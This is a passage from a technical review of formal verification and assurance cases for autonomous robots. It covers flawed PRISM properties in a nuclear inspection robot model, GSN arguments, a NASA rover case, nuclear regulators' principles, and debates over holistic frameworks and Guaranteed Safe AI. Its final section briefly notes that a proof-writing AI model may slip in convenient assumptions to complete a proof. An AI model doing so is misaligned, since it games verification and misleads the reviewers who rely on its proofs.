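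This check alone does not ensure that the wrapper acts. A wrapper that froze after a red reading would pass, because it would never issue a wrong command. The other check rules out freezing, which is a deadlock. A wrapper that passes both checks must therefore offer the right command after each reading, although neither check limits how long it may take.

### A warning in every mission

FDR4 does not calculate probabilities, so Abeywickrama and colleagues also wrote a model for PRISM, a probabilistic model checker. The model is a Markov chain, in which every possible next step has a fixed probability. Each move has a 1% chance of taking the robot into a forbidden zone. Otherwise the robot reaches the next waypoint and takes a reading, which has a 90% chance of being safe, an 8% chance of being a warning and a 2% chance of being critical.

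A move therefore ends at the right waypoint with a safe reading 0.99 × 0.9 = 89.1% of the time. All four moves do so with probability 0.891⁴, or about 63%. In these missions, nothing triggers the wrapper to leave patrol mode.

One of the 17 properties is supposed to guarantee that warning-level radiation always triggers caution mode:

P>=1 [F (rad=1 & sw=1)]

Here rad=1 means the latest reading is a warning, and sw=1 means the wrapper is in caution mode. According to the PRISM manual, a formula of this form means "eventually", with probability 1. The property therefore requires a warning in practically every mission, which is impossible if 63% of missions have only safe readings. In the printed model, the true probability is about 18%. The matching property for critical radiation has the same mistake, and its probability is about 5%.

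The intended property is a response:

P>=1 [G ((rad=1 & sw=0) => F sw=1)]

Whenever the robot reads a warning in patrol mode, the wrapper must eventually switch to caution. A mission without warnings now passes. The designer should also check that a warning can occur, because otherwise the property holds vacuously.

### Moving before the wrapper reacts

The printed model fails the intended property too. The paper describes the navigator and the wrapper as synchronised, but in the listing they share no actions, so only one of them acts at each step. According to PRISM's manual page *Parallel Composition*, each available command in a model of this type is equally likely to be selected.

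Suppose the robot reads a warning at the first waypoint. Four commands are available: driving on, switching to caution, and two operator commands that change neither the position nor the mode. Driving on and switching are equally likely, so half the time the robot drives to the next waypoint at full speed before the wrapper reacts. The new reading then replaces the old one, and if it is safe, there is no longer a warning to trigger the wrapper. About a third of the missions with a warning never enter caution mode.

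The same thing happens after a critical reading, and it makes the robot look more successful. If the wrapper always reacted first, a mission would succeed only if all four moves avoided forbidden zones and none of the first three readings was critical:

0.99⁴ × 0.98³ ≈ 90.4%

In the printed model, the robot escapes half of the emergency stops, so the probability of success is

0.99⁴ × 0.99³ ≈ 93.2%

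The designer could fix this by allowing moves in patrol mode only after a safe reading, and in caution mode only if the reading is not critical. The response property then holds. Engineers would have to measure whether a real wrapper reacts before the wheels turn again, because that depends on its sensor and processor.

### Other answers from the printed model

Several other properties do not measure what their descriptions promise:

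| English description | Result in the printed model |
|---|---|
| Probability that the battery falls below the safe threshold | About 83%, although the robot never aborts |
| Probability of finishing within five navigation steps | About 5%, although every successful mission takes four moves |
| Expected number of moves before the mission ends | Infinite |
| Operator input never occurs outside patrol mode | Fails, although the wrapper accepts none there |

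The battery starts at 100%, each patrol move uses 20 points, and the abort threshold is 30%. The battery is still at 40% or more before the fourth move and falls to 20% after it, but by then the mission is over. The abort command can therefore never run, so the model provides no evidence that aborting works.

Operator commands and moves both count as steps toward the time limit. In patrol mode after a safe reading, only one step in three is a move.

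The expected number of moves is infinite because, in about 3% of missions, the robot enters emergency mode, stays where it is and never reaches a state that counts as the end. PRISM's *Reward-based properties* explains that an expected total is infinite if the run may never reach its target. The expected radiation exposure and the expected times in caution mode and at a standstill are infinite for the same reason.

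The last property uses a variable that becomes true when an operator gives a command in patrol mode and then stays true. If the robot later enters caution mode, the formula counts the old command as a violation.

The two models also differ in how the robot behaves. The RoboChart specification requires full speed after every green reading, but the wrapper in the PRISM model cannot return from caution to patrol. Abeywickrama and colleagues may have run a corrected version of the PRISM model, but a reviewer of the assurance case would need to know which version produced the evidence.

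### How a result becomes evidence

Many assurance cases use Goal Structuring Notation, or GSN, which draws the argument as a diagram. Yan, Foster and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Evidence Generation for Assurance Cases of Control Software for Robots*, describe its six main elements, which could look like this for the nuclear robot:

| Element | Purpose | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | A claim | The robot slows down when radiation is raised |
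| Strategy | How to divide a goal into smaller ones | Consider each radiation level separately |
| Solution | The evidence for a goal | PRISM's result for the response property |
| Context | How to interpret a goal | The dose that counts as raised |
| Assumption | What the argument takes for granted | The radiation sensor is accurate |
| Justification | Why a step is acceptable | Why two thresholds are enough |

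A model checker's result becomes evidence when someone attaches it to a goal as a solution. Abeywickrama and colleagues wrote a plugin, PRISM2GSN, that does this automatically. When the user saves the file of properties, the plugin runs PRISM, extracts the results and writes a new argument for AdvoCATE, an assurance-case tool. The top goal is that all the properties hold. Below that, each property has its own goal, with the formula as context and PRISM's result as the solution. Users must still link the FDR4 results by hand.

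This prevents copying mistakes and outdated results, though not completely. As the paper describes it, the plugin reacts only to changes to the properties file. If an engineer raises the chance of entering a forbidden zone from 1% to 2% in the model file, the old argument stays in place until someone saves the properties file again.

The plugin also can't determine whether a result is good enough. Eleven of the 17 properties produce a number instead of a verdict. In the printed model, the robot enters a forbidden zone in about 3.9% of missions, which supports a claim of safety only if someone has set and justified a higher limit.

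Yan and colleagues automate more of the process. An engineer fills in a template in restricted English, and their software turns it into a formula and passes it to FDR, PRISM or the theorem prover Isabelle. The software then replaces the old evidence for the relevant claim with the new result. It also records failed checks, so the case shows which claims lack support. The FDR and PRISM versions of a model come from the same RoboChart original, which avoids inconsistencies like the one about caution mode.

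The time saved comes mainly from later updates. Filling in a template takes 5 to 10 minutes, while writing a formula directly takes 3 to 10 and updating the case by hand takes another 1 or 2, so using the template is hardly faster the first time. When the model changes, however, the software can repeat all the checks without anyone rewriting the requirements.

A case can be complete in form and still weak. One of Yan and colleagues' examples is a robot that delivers mail to eight offices and moves at random between neighbouring ones. The claim that it delivers the mail rests on three properties:

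- For each office, the probability that the battery runs out there is below 0.5.
- The average number of moves before the battery runs out is above 8.
- At least one possible path never leaves the robot stuck.

A robot that is certain to run out of power eventually could satisfy all three. It might have a one-in-eight chance of stopping at each office, last nine moves on average, and have one path on which it never gets stuck, though that path has probability zero. The mail might not arrive even though there would be evidence for every goal.

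### An earlier case: the inspection rover

In *Integrating Formal Verification and Assurance*, Bourbouh, Farrell and colleagues from NASA and two universities used an assurance case to connect results from different tools. Their simulated rover explores a square grid, visits the places that are hotter than expected and recharges when necessary. An earlier study, *Heterogeneous Verification of an Autonomous Curiosity Rover* (2020), also checked each component with a suitable tool but left linking the results for future work.

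The team began with the hazards. They identified 25, including a flat battery and a collision, and wrote 28 requirements in FRET, the restricted-English tool from the debris-grasping case. CoCoSim turned the design into a form that the model checker Kind2 could read. Kind2 then tried to derive the requirements for the whole rover from the contracts of its components:

| Requirement | Result |
|---|---|
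| The battery never runs out | Proved in under 20 seconds |
| The rover visits every reachable hot spot | Proved for grids up to 4 × 4; larger ones did not finish |
| The rover never hits an obstacle | Not proved for the whole rover, because the vision system had no model |

The battery proof was quick because it involved only two components. Before each leg, the rover checks whether it has enough charge to reach the next hot spot and then drive from there to the charger. If not, it recharges first. The proof depends on an assumption about how much charge each move uses, so the rover is also designed to return to the charger if that assumption fails.

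For collisions, the researchers used a different method, Event-B, to prove that the planner never returns a route through a known obstacle. Event-B does not search every state, so it also worked on larger grids. The result is weaker than the requirement, because the vision system may miss an obstacle or the rover's position estimate may be wrong.

AdvoCATE brought these results together. Under the battery requirement, Bourbouh and colleagues did not simply attach Kind2's answer. They added four goals that have to hold before the answer counts as evidence:

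- The formula means the same as the English requirement.
- The verification tools are trustworthy.
- The different models describe the same design.
- The result is valid, given its dependencies and hidden assumptions.

The automatically generated argument for the nuclear robot lacks these goals. The first would have prompted a reviewer to compare "always triggers caution" with the formula, and the third to compare the two versions of caution mode. But meeting such goals takes work. The rover team had four specialists, relied on manual reviews where no tool could compare the models, and describes much of the integration as ad hoc.

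### After the robot goes to work

Abeywickrama and colleagues have so far only proposed the runtime and post-deployment stages. During operation, monitors would compare the robot's surroundings with the assumptions in the assurance case. If an assumption failed, or a confidence score fell below a limit such as 0.95, the software would reopen the affected goal. After a software update, it would sort the goals into valid, invalid and uncertain. Engineers would then decide which evidence to renew first, based on its cost and importance for safety.

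Users currently insert the labels for all this by hand after the plugin generates the argument. The researchers name several methods for calculating confidence but have not implemented any.

Monitoring rare events would also be slow. If the real chance of entering a forbidden zone were 2% per move instead of 1%, the probability of a successful mission in the printed model would fall from 93.2% to 89.5%. But 100 missions involve at most 400 moves, so the engineers would see about eight entries instead of four, a difference that could easily be due to chance. They would also learn the true rate only through the accidents the case is meant to prevent. A monitor on something more frequent, such as how far the robot strays from its planned path, could give an earlier warning.

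### What the nuclear regulators ask for

Abeywickrama and colleagues compare their framework with *Considerations for Developing Artificial Intelligence Systems in Nuclear Applications* (2024), by the Canadian Nuclear Safety Commission, the UK Office for Nuclear Regulation and the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission. According to the British regulator's announcement, *New paper's international considerations for AI in the nuclear sector* (2024), international regulators had never before written joint principles on AI in this sector. The document states that it is neither requirements nor guidance, so following it does not get a robot approved.

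The three regulators ask developers to start from existing nuclear standards and identify what they don't cover when a system contains AI. They recommend the simplest technology that can do the job and several independent layers of protection. People who supervise an AI system need training in how it fails and a clear way to take over, because they may stop paying attention to a system that usually works. After deployment, operators should watch for changes in the data and the system's performance. Developers should document how the system can fail and why the remaining risk is acceptable.

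The regulators sort AI systems by how serious a failure would be and how independently the system acts. The most demanding group contains systems whose failure could significantly affect safety and whose output people can't check in time. Abeywickrama and colleagues match the robot's three modes to three of the four groups, with emergency retrieval in the most demanding. The groups fit the modes poorly because they classify whole systems, and because a robot that has halted and is waiting for help acts less independently than one on patrol.

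The wrapper fits the principles better. The regulators say that there is currently no way to quantify how often an AI component will fail. They suggest using conventional systems to limit its outputs, so that trust can rest on the overall design. A wrapper with fixed thresholds is such a system, and its 209 states are few enough to check completely. It still depends on the radiation sensor and on reacting in time.

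The researchers made the comparison with the regulators' principles themselves, and the regulators did not assess the robot. In their 2026 report on reliable autonomous systems, Farrell and colleagues still list demonstrating acceptable assurance for autonomy in nuclear settings as an open problem.

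## Proposals for a single framework covering the whole design

One model of the nuclear robot allowed it to return from caution to patrol and the other did not, so an assurance case built from both would have contained a contradiction. Researchers who propose "holistic" frameworks want to prevent such contradictions by connecting the stages of a design from the start, but the word "holistic" is vague about what the framework would have to do.

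A single framework would have to preserve a requirement's meaning when it is translated between formal languages. The debris-grasping robot's "eventually" became "always" in the monitor only because people rewrote the formula by hand. The framework would also have to pass assumptions from one part of the design to another. If CoGoMo limits a platoon to nine followers, the protocol that admits new cars needs the same limit.

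It would have to combine proofs with statistics. Part of this is easy. If E and S together entail R, then R can fail only when E or S fails, so

P(R fails) ≤ P(E fails) + P(S fails)

Suppose engineers prove that the software always satisfies S, and estimate from data that E fails on one mission in 500. If the estimate is right, the requirement fails on at most one mission in 500.

Lastly, the framework would have to identify what to recheck after a change. If a new component refines the old one's contract, the proofs about the rest of the system still hold. Test results are less durable, so engineers who retrain a perception network have to test it again even if its contract stays the same. In *Assured Autonomy*, the report of a series of US workshops, Topcu, Bliss and colleagues (2020) call assurance "context-dependent and not once and for all" and want each assurance argument to include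 how sensitive it is to shifts in its context.

### The thesis's own pipeline

Mallozzi's thesis covers all five stages, but its chapters mostly stand alone. The follower limit comes from chapter 6, but chapter 2 checks the joining protocol with at most five cars, so the limit has no effect there. The racing car's reward was not derived from a contract.

CROME, the framework at the end of the thesis, connects more of the stages. It checks goals as contracts, synthesises controllers from them and coordinates the controllers. It should also cope well with some changes because each context has its own controller. For example, a new daytime task on the same map requires new synthesis only for the day controller. But pausing a controller changes what "the next step" means, which is why the robot registered a visitor seven steps late. CROME also does not model probabilities, and its proof assumes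 that every move succeeds.

A project poster by Nuzzo (2024), who co-wrote three of the thesis's papers, still lists a holistic framework as a goal. It adds stochastic contracts and computer-aided assurance cases, which would address the missing probabilities. The European project FOCETA had a similar aim. According to CORDIS, the European Commission's research database, the project produced a methodology with two design workflows and open-source tools, a way to connect simulations into digital twins, and a framework for safety at runtime.

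### Licensing a machine like a pilot

Fisher, Mascardi and colleagues (2020), in *Towards a Framework for Certification of Reliable Autonomous Systems*, start with regulation. They argue that current certification often assumes a finite, unchanging set of hazards that engineers can fully identify beforehand. Existing rules also leave out whatever a trained person would know. No one has to tell an air traffic controller not to direct two planes into each other, but a software specification has to include that rule. Fisher and colleagues therefore suggest deriving properties from the way authorities license and assess people.

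Their framework divides an autonomous system into three layers:

| Layer | Task | Counterpart in aviation |
|---|---|---|
| Reactions | Respond to sensor readings through low-level control | Autopilot |
| Rules | Follow the regulations in normal situations | Rules of the air |
| Principles | Decide what to do when something unexpected happens | Airmanship |

If a system is designed in layers, engineers can verify each layer with a suitable technique. If the upper layers have explicit beliefs and goals, engineers can also use a model checker to examine why the system made a choice. For example, a car may break the speed limit because it has the wrong limit stored or because speeding is the only way to avoid a crash, and a log of its speed would look the same in both cases.

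The layers organise the work but don't specify how the results fit together. A proof that the rules layer always chooses a legal manoeuvre is useful only if the reactions layer carries the manoeuvre out, and this assumption has to be stated. The boundary between rules and principles also needs a precise definition of "unexpected". A car stuck behind a badly parked vehicle has a reason to cross a solid white line, but a loose definition would let it cross whenever traffic is slow.

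Fisher and colleagues also ask regulators to specify how busy a system will be. Otherwise an air traffic system could pass vacuously, for example because its model never contains more than one aircraft.

### One description of the world, used twice

*Towards a Holistic Approach to Verification and Validation of Autonomous Cognitive Systems* (Ferrando, Dennis and colleagues, 2021) sets out in detail a method in which the model checker and the runtime monitor share one description of the surroundings. Dennis illustrates the method with a cruise-control program that receives four true-or-false facts: whether accelerating is safe, whether the car is at the speed limit, whether the driver is braking and whether the driver is accelerating.

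With no assumptions, a model checker has to consider 2⁴ = 16 combinations at each reading. If the driver accelerates only when it is safe and never presses both pedals, 10 remain. Over five readings, these assumptions reduce the number of possible sequences from about a million to 100,000.

The designer writes such assumptions in a small language with three kinds of constraint. "When" means one fact can hold only while another does, "before" puts two facts in order, and "cause" means an action always leads to a certain observation. A compiler turns the constraints into a single formal description of the permitted sequences of events, so an assumption keeps its meaning from design to operation without anyone having to copy it by hand.

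A "cause" constraint could have exposed the mistake in the platoon model, where a request to change lane always led to a report that the car had done so. If the program went on to another action without that report, the monitor would raise an alarm. But the constraint has no deadline, so if the driver did nothing and no further event arrived, the monitor would wait forever.

The monitor also reads facts that other software has extracted from the sensor data. If that software wrongly reports that accelerating is safe, the cruise control and the monitor both accept the report. The method can detect observations that contradict the assumptions, but it cannot verify the observations themselves. It also does not estimate how often an assumption fails, which is a number required to apply the inequality.

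*Towards the Verification of Safety-critical Autonomous Systems in Dynamic Environments* (2016) is a precursor to this idea. It describes a system verified under assumptions and a monitor that checks those assumptions at runtime. With the monitor, the safety property also held in some parts of the environment that the assumptions did not cover.

### Guaranteed Safe AI

The most ambitious proposal comes from AI safety research. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), by David Dalrymple, Joar Skalse, Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and others, calls for a world model, a safety specification and a verifier. The world model describes mathematically how an AI system affects its surroundings, and the safety specification describes which effects are acceptable. The verifier must produce a proof, which others can check, that the system meets the specification according to the world model. The guarantee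 may be a bound on the probability of harm.

In Jackson's terms, the world model is E, and the safety specification is R because it concerns effects in the world. The verifier shows that R follows from E and the AI system's behaviour. In principle, this does well on all four demands. A single world model gives each formula the same meaning throughout the design, keeps the assumptions in one place and can contain probabilities. The verifier can run again after the model changes.

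In 2024, the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) launched Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme, with Dalrymple as director. In the original plan, AI would help experts write world models and then find solutions, with proofs, for areas such as electricity grids.

Critics doubt that anyone can write an adequate world model. Andrew Dickson argued in a 2024 essay, *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, that proofs are about symbols and that the threats people most worry about are too complex to model. Proving that a new DNA sequence is harmless, for example, would require a detailed model of the human body.

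Supporters answer that a world model can leave a range of possibilities open instead of predicting everything, and the guarantee holds if the truth lies within that range. For example, a car's safety shield can assume the worst braking it might have on ice, though the car would then start to brake 50 metres from a wall. This is a good answer for cars and electricity grids, but for DNA sequences the range would have to be so wide that the verifier would approve almost nothing.

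The inequality also limits how much a stronger proof can reduce risk. Suppose a proof bounds the risk of harm at one in a million per day if the world model is right, and there is a one-in-a-thousand chance each day that the model omits something important. The total risk could then be about one in a thousand per day. Lowering the proven bound to zero would hardly change that total, so the effort should go into improving the model.

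Another objection is that nobody can define "harm" mathematically. Starting with narrow tasks avoids this problem. For example, engineers already have numerical limits for the frequency of a power grid. But a guarantee for a grid controller does not extend to a general-purpose assistant.

Large neural networks are also too complex to verify directly. Supporters propose instead to verify the network's output, such as a plan or a small controller. That works when the output is easy to analyse. If the output is a computer command, the world model has to predict the command's effects, which is also the hard part of enforcing rules on language-model agents.

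### Is simulation the only way to validate the whole?

Some of the sharpest critics of formal frameworks helped create the field. Joseph Sifakis shared the Turing Award for model checking, and David Harel invented statecharts, a widely used notation for state machines. Their 2022 paper *Trustworthy Autonomous System Development*, which builds on earlier papers with Assaf Marron, argues that autonomous systems are too complex for traditional model-based techniques and that only simulation and testing can realistically validate a whole system.

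Proponents of a single framework argue that traditional engineering needs requirements that are clear from the start and that engineers can divide among the components. Nobody has such requirements for autonomous systems. Risk analysis examines hazards one at a time, and one catalogue for autonomous vehicles lists 176 types. Learned components are hard to analyse because nobody can explain their decisions.

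Sifakis and Harel's last step concerns groups of systems, such as vehicle platoons, where the number of vehicles, their positions and their roles all change. Since no algorithm can verify every protocol for groups of any size, they conclude that formal verification of the global properties of autonomous systems "is not feasible". They add that systems that are safe individually can fail as a group, as when four cars at a four-way stop all obey the right-of-way rule and wait for each other forever.

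Formal-methods researchers have answers to parts of this, though not in direct reply. Dennis points out that the program making the high-level decisions usually receives facts such as "the threshold has been reached" rather than exact sensor values, so its state space is discrete and a model checker can search it. Luckcuck accepts that some environments cannot be modelled accurately enough, and so recommends monitors.

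The undecidability argument proves less than Sifakis and Harel conclude, because a particular protocol may still have a proof for any number of vehicles, as the induction on safety indices showed. A model checker would also find the deadlock at the four-way stop almost immediately, since it involves only four cars. Their stronger point is that somebody has to think to model that junction, and nobody can list every such situation.

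Simulation has the same weakness. Sifakis and Harel reject the claim that a low accident rate per simulated mile nearly guarantees safety, because some miles test the car much more than others. Suppose a car drives 10 million simulated miles without a failure. With 95% confidence, it fails less than once in 3.3 million miles like those. But the simulator may never include a pedestrian with an umbrella. If the car meets one every 10,000 real miles and misjudges one in a hundred of them, it fails about once in a million miles.

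They therefore want the simulation to be based on rigorous models too. Their design has a simulator, a generator that steers it towards risky scenarios, and a monitor that checks each run against formal properties. They also recommend "relative verification", in which engineers prove the conventional components correct while assuming the AI components are correct. This is close to what their opponents do, and the remaining disagreement is mainly about how much of the final judgement can rest on proof.

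### What researchers have been doing

The literature mostly consists of work on single stages. Azaiez and colleagues began with 20,764 search results covering 2007 to 2024 and reduced them to 181 papers in which researchers applied formal methods to autonomous robots. A paper can count under more than one approach:

| Approach | Papers |
|---|---|
| Model checking | 130 |
| Runtime verification | 24 |
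| Theorem proving | 18 |
| Synthesis of plans | 17 |
| Synthesis of controllers | 15 |
| Formal specification alone | 6 |

Only 31 papers, or 17%, combined different approaches, compared with 13% in an earlier survey that ended in 2018. Runtime verification has grown substantially since 2013, and theorem proving has become more common in recent years. Learned components appeared in 31 papers, at most six in any year, though the yearly number has been rising since 2018.

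The increase from 13% to 17% is weak evidence of a trend, because the two surveys used different search terms and databases. The ranking may also partly reflect the search terms, which included model checking, runtime verification and theorem proving. Azaiez and colleagues acknowledge both problems. They also left out two large databases, Scopus and Springer Link, and could export only 999 results from Google Scholar.

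### A roadmap of more than twenty years

Farrell and colleagues describe one way to combine methods in *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems*, a June 2026 report from a 30-person workshop held two years earlier. Every subsystem has a contract in a shared logic, and engineers verify each subsystem with whatever technique suits it. Farrell and colleagues do not know how to turn the results into an overall level of confidence. They also ask how engineers can be sure that different techniques are verifying the same property. The debris-grasping and nuclear robots show that this is a practical problem.

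Another of their challenges is perception, where the severity of an error depends on the situation. Mistaking a give-way sign for a stop sign is much less serious than mistaking it for a 30 mph sign, so an engineer can learn little about safety from a single accuracy figure. They also warn that designers can constrain a system so tightly that it is safe only because it is no longer meaningfully autonomous.

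Their roadmap lists these deliverables:

| Period | Deliverables |
|---|---|
| 0–10 years | Benchmark case studies, standard terminology, scoring rubrics, templates for evidence |
| 10–20 years | Languages for component contracts, synthesis of monitors, reusable patterns for assurance cases, tools that work together |
| Over 20 years | Systems that monitor and verify themselves, broad acceptance by regulators, certified systems that combine learned and symbolic AI |

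A holistic framework depends most on the contract languages and compatible tools, which are 10 to 20 years away by this estimate. The estimate seems too cautious for the parts that already exist. Pacti computes contracts for whole systems, and Ferrando and colleagues generate monitors automatically, though neither tool handles everything a system with learned components would need. The estimate may also be too cautious about proofs, which take much less effort to produce now than at the time of the workshop.

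### When proofs become cheap

Proof used to require rare experts and a great deal of time. In 2009, Gerwin Klein and colleagues announced a proof that seL4, an operating-system kernel with about 8,700 lines of C, met its specification. The proof ran to about 200,000 lines, and the work took roughly 20 person-years, including the development of tools, which is more than most robot projects could commit.

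As of 2026, AI models can write long proofs that a proof checker such as Lean accepts. The checker uses a small, trusted program to check every step, so it doesn't matter whether a person or an AI wrote the proof, or whether anyone can follow it. For autonomous systems, this could make it practical to verify the code itself instead of a simplified model of it. One candidate is the debris robot's point-cloud filter, which no team at the 2022 verification contest fully verified.

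Proofs that took little effort to produce would also help meet two of the demands on a framework. Engineers could have an AI model prove that a translation from one formal language to another preserves meaning, or that two models of a robot behave alike. Attempting the second kind of proof would have revealed the mismatch between the nuclear robot's models. After a software update, engineers could run all the proofs again.

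Engineers can also use the same tools to look for vacuous specifications, for example by asking a model to prove that the assumptions contradict each other.

But the checker only establishes that the theorem follows from its assumptions and definitions. A model will prove a vacuous requirement, such as the debris robot's requirement about candidate grasps, as readily as a useful one. The seL4 proof assumed that the compiler and hardware worked correctly, and a proof about a robot has to assume much more, including how the robot's sensors fail and how people behave around it. People therefore have to review the theorem's statement carefully, especially if the model that wrote the proof also chose the assumptions, since adding a convenient assumption is often the easiest way to complete a proof.

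A faster prover also does not speed up collecting evidence about the world. For example, it can take months of trials to show that failures are rare.
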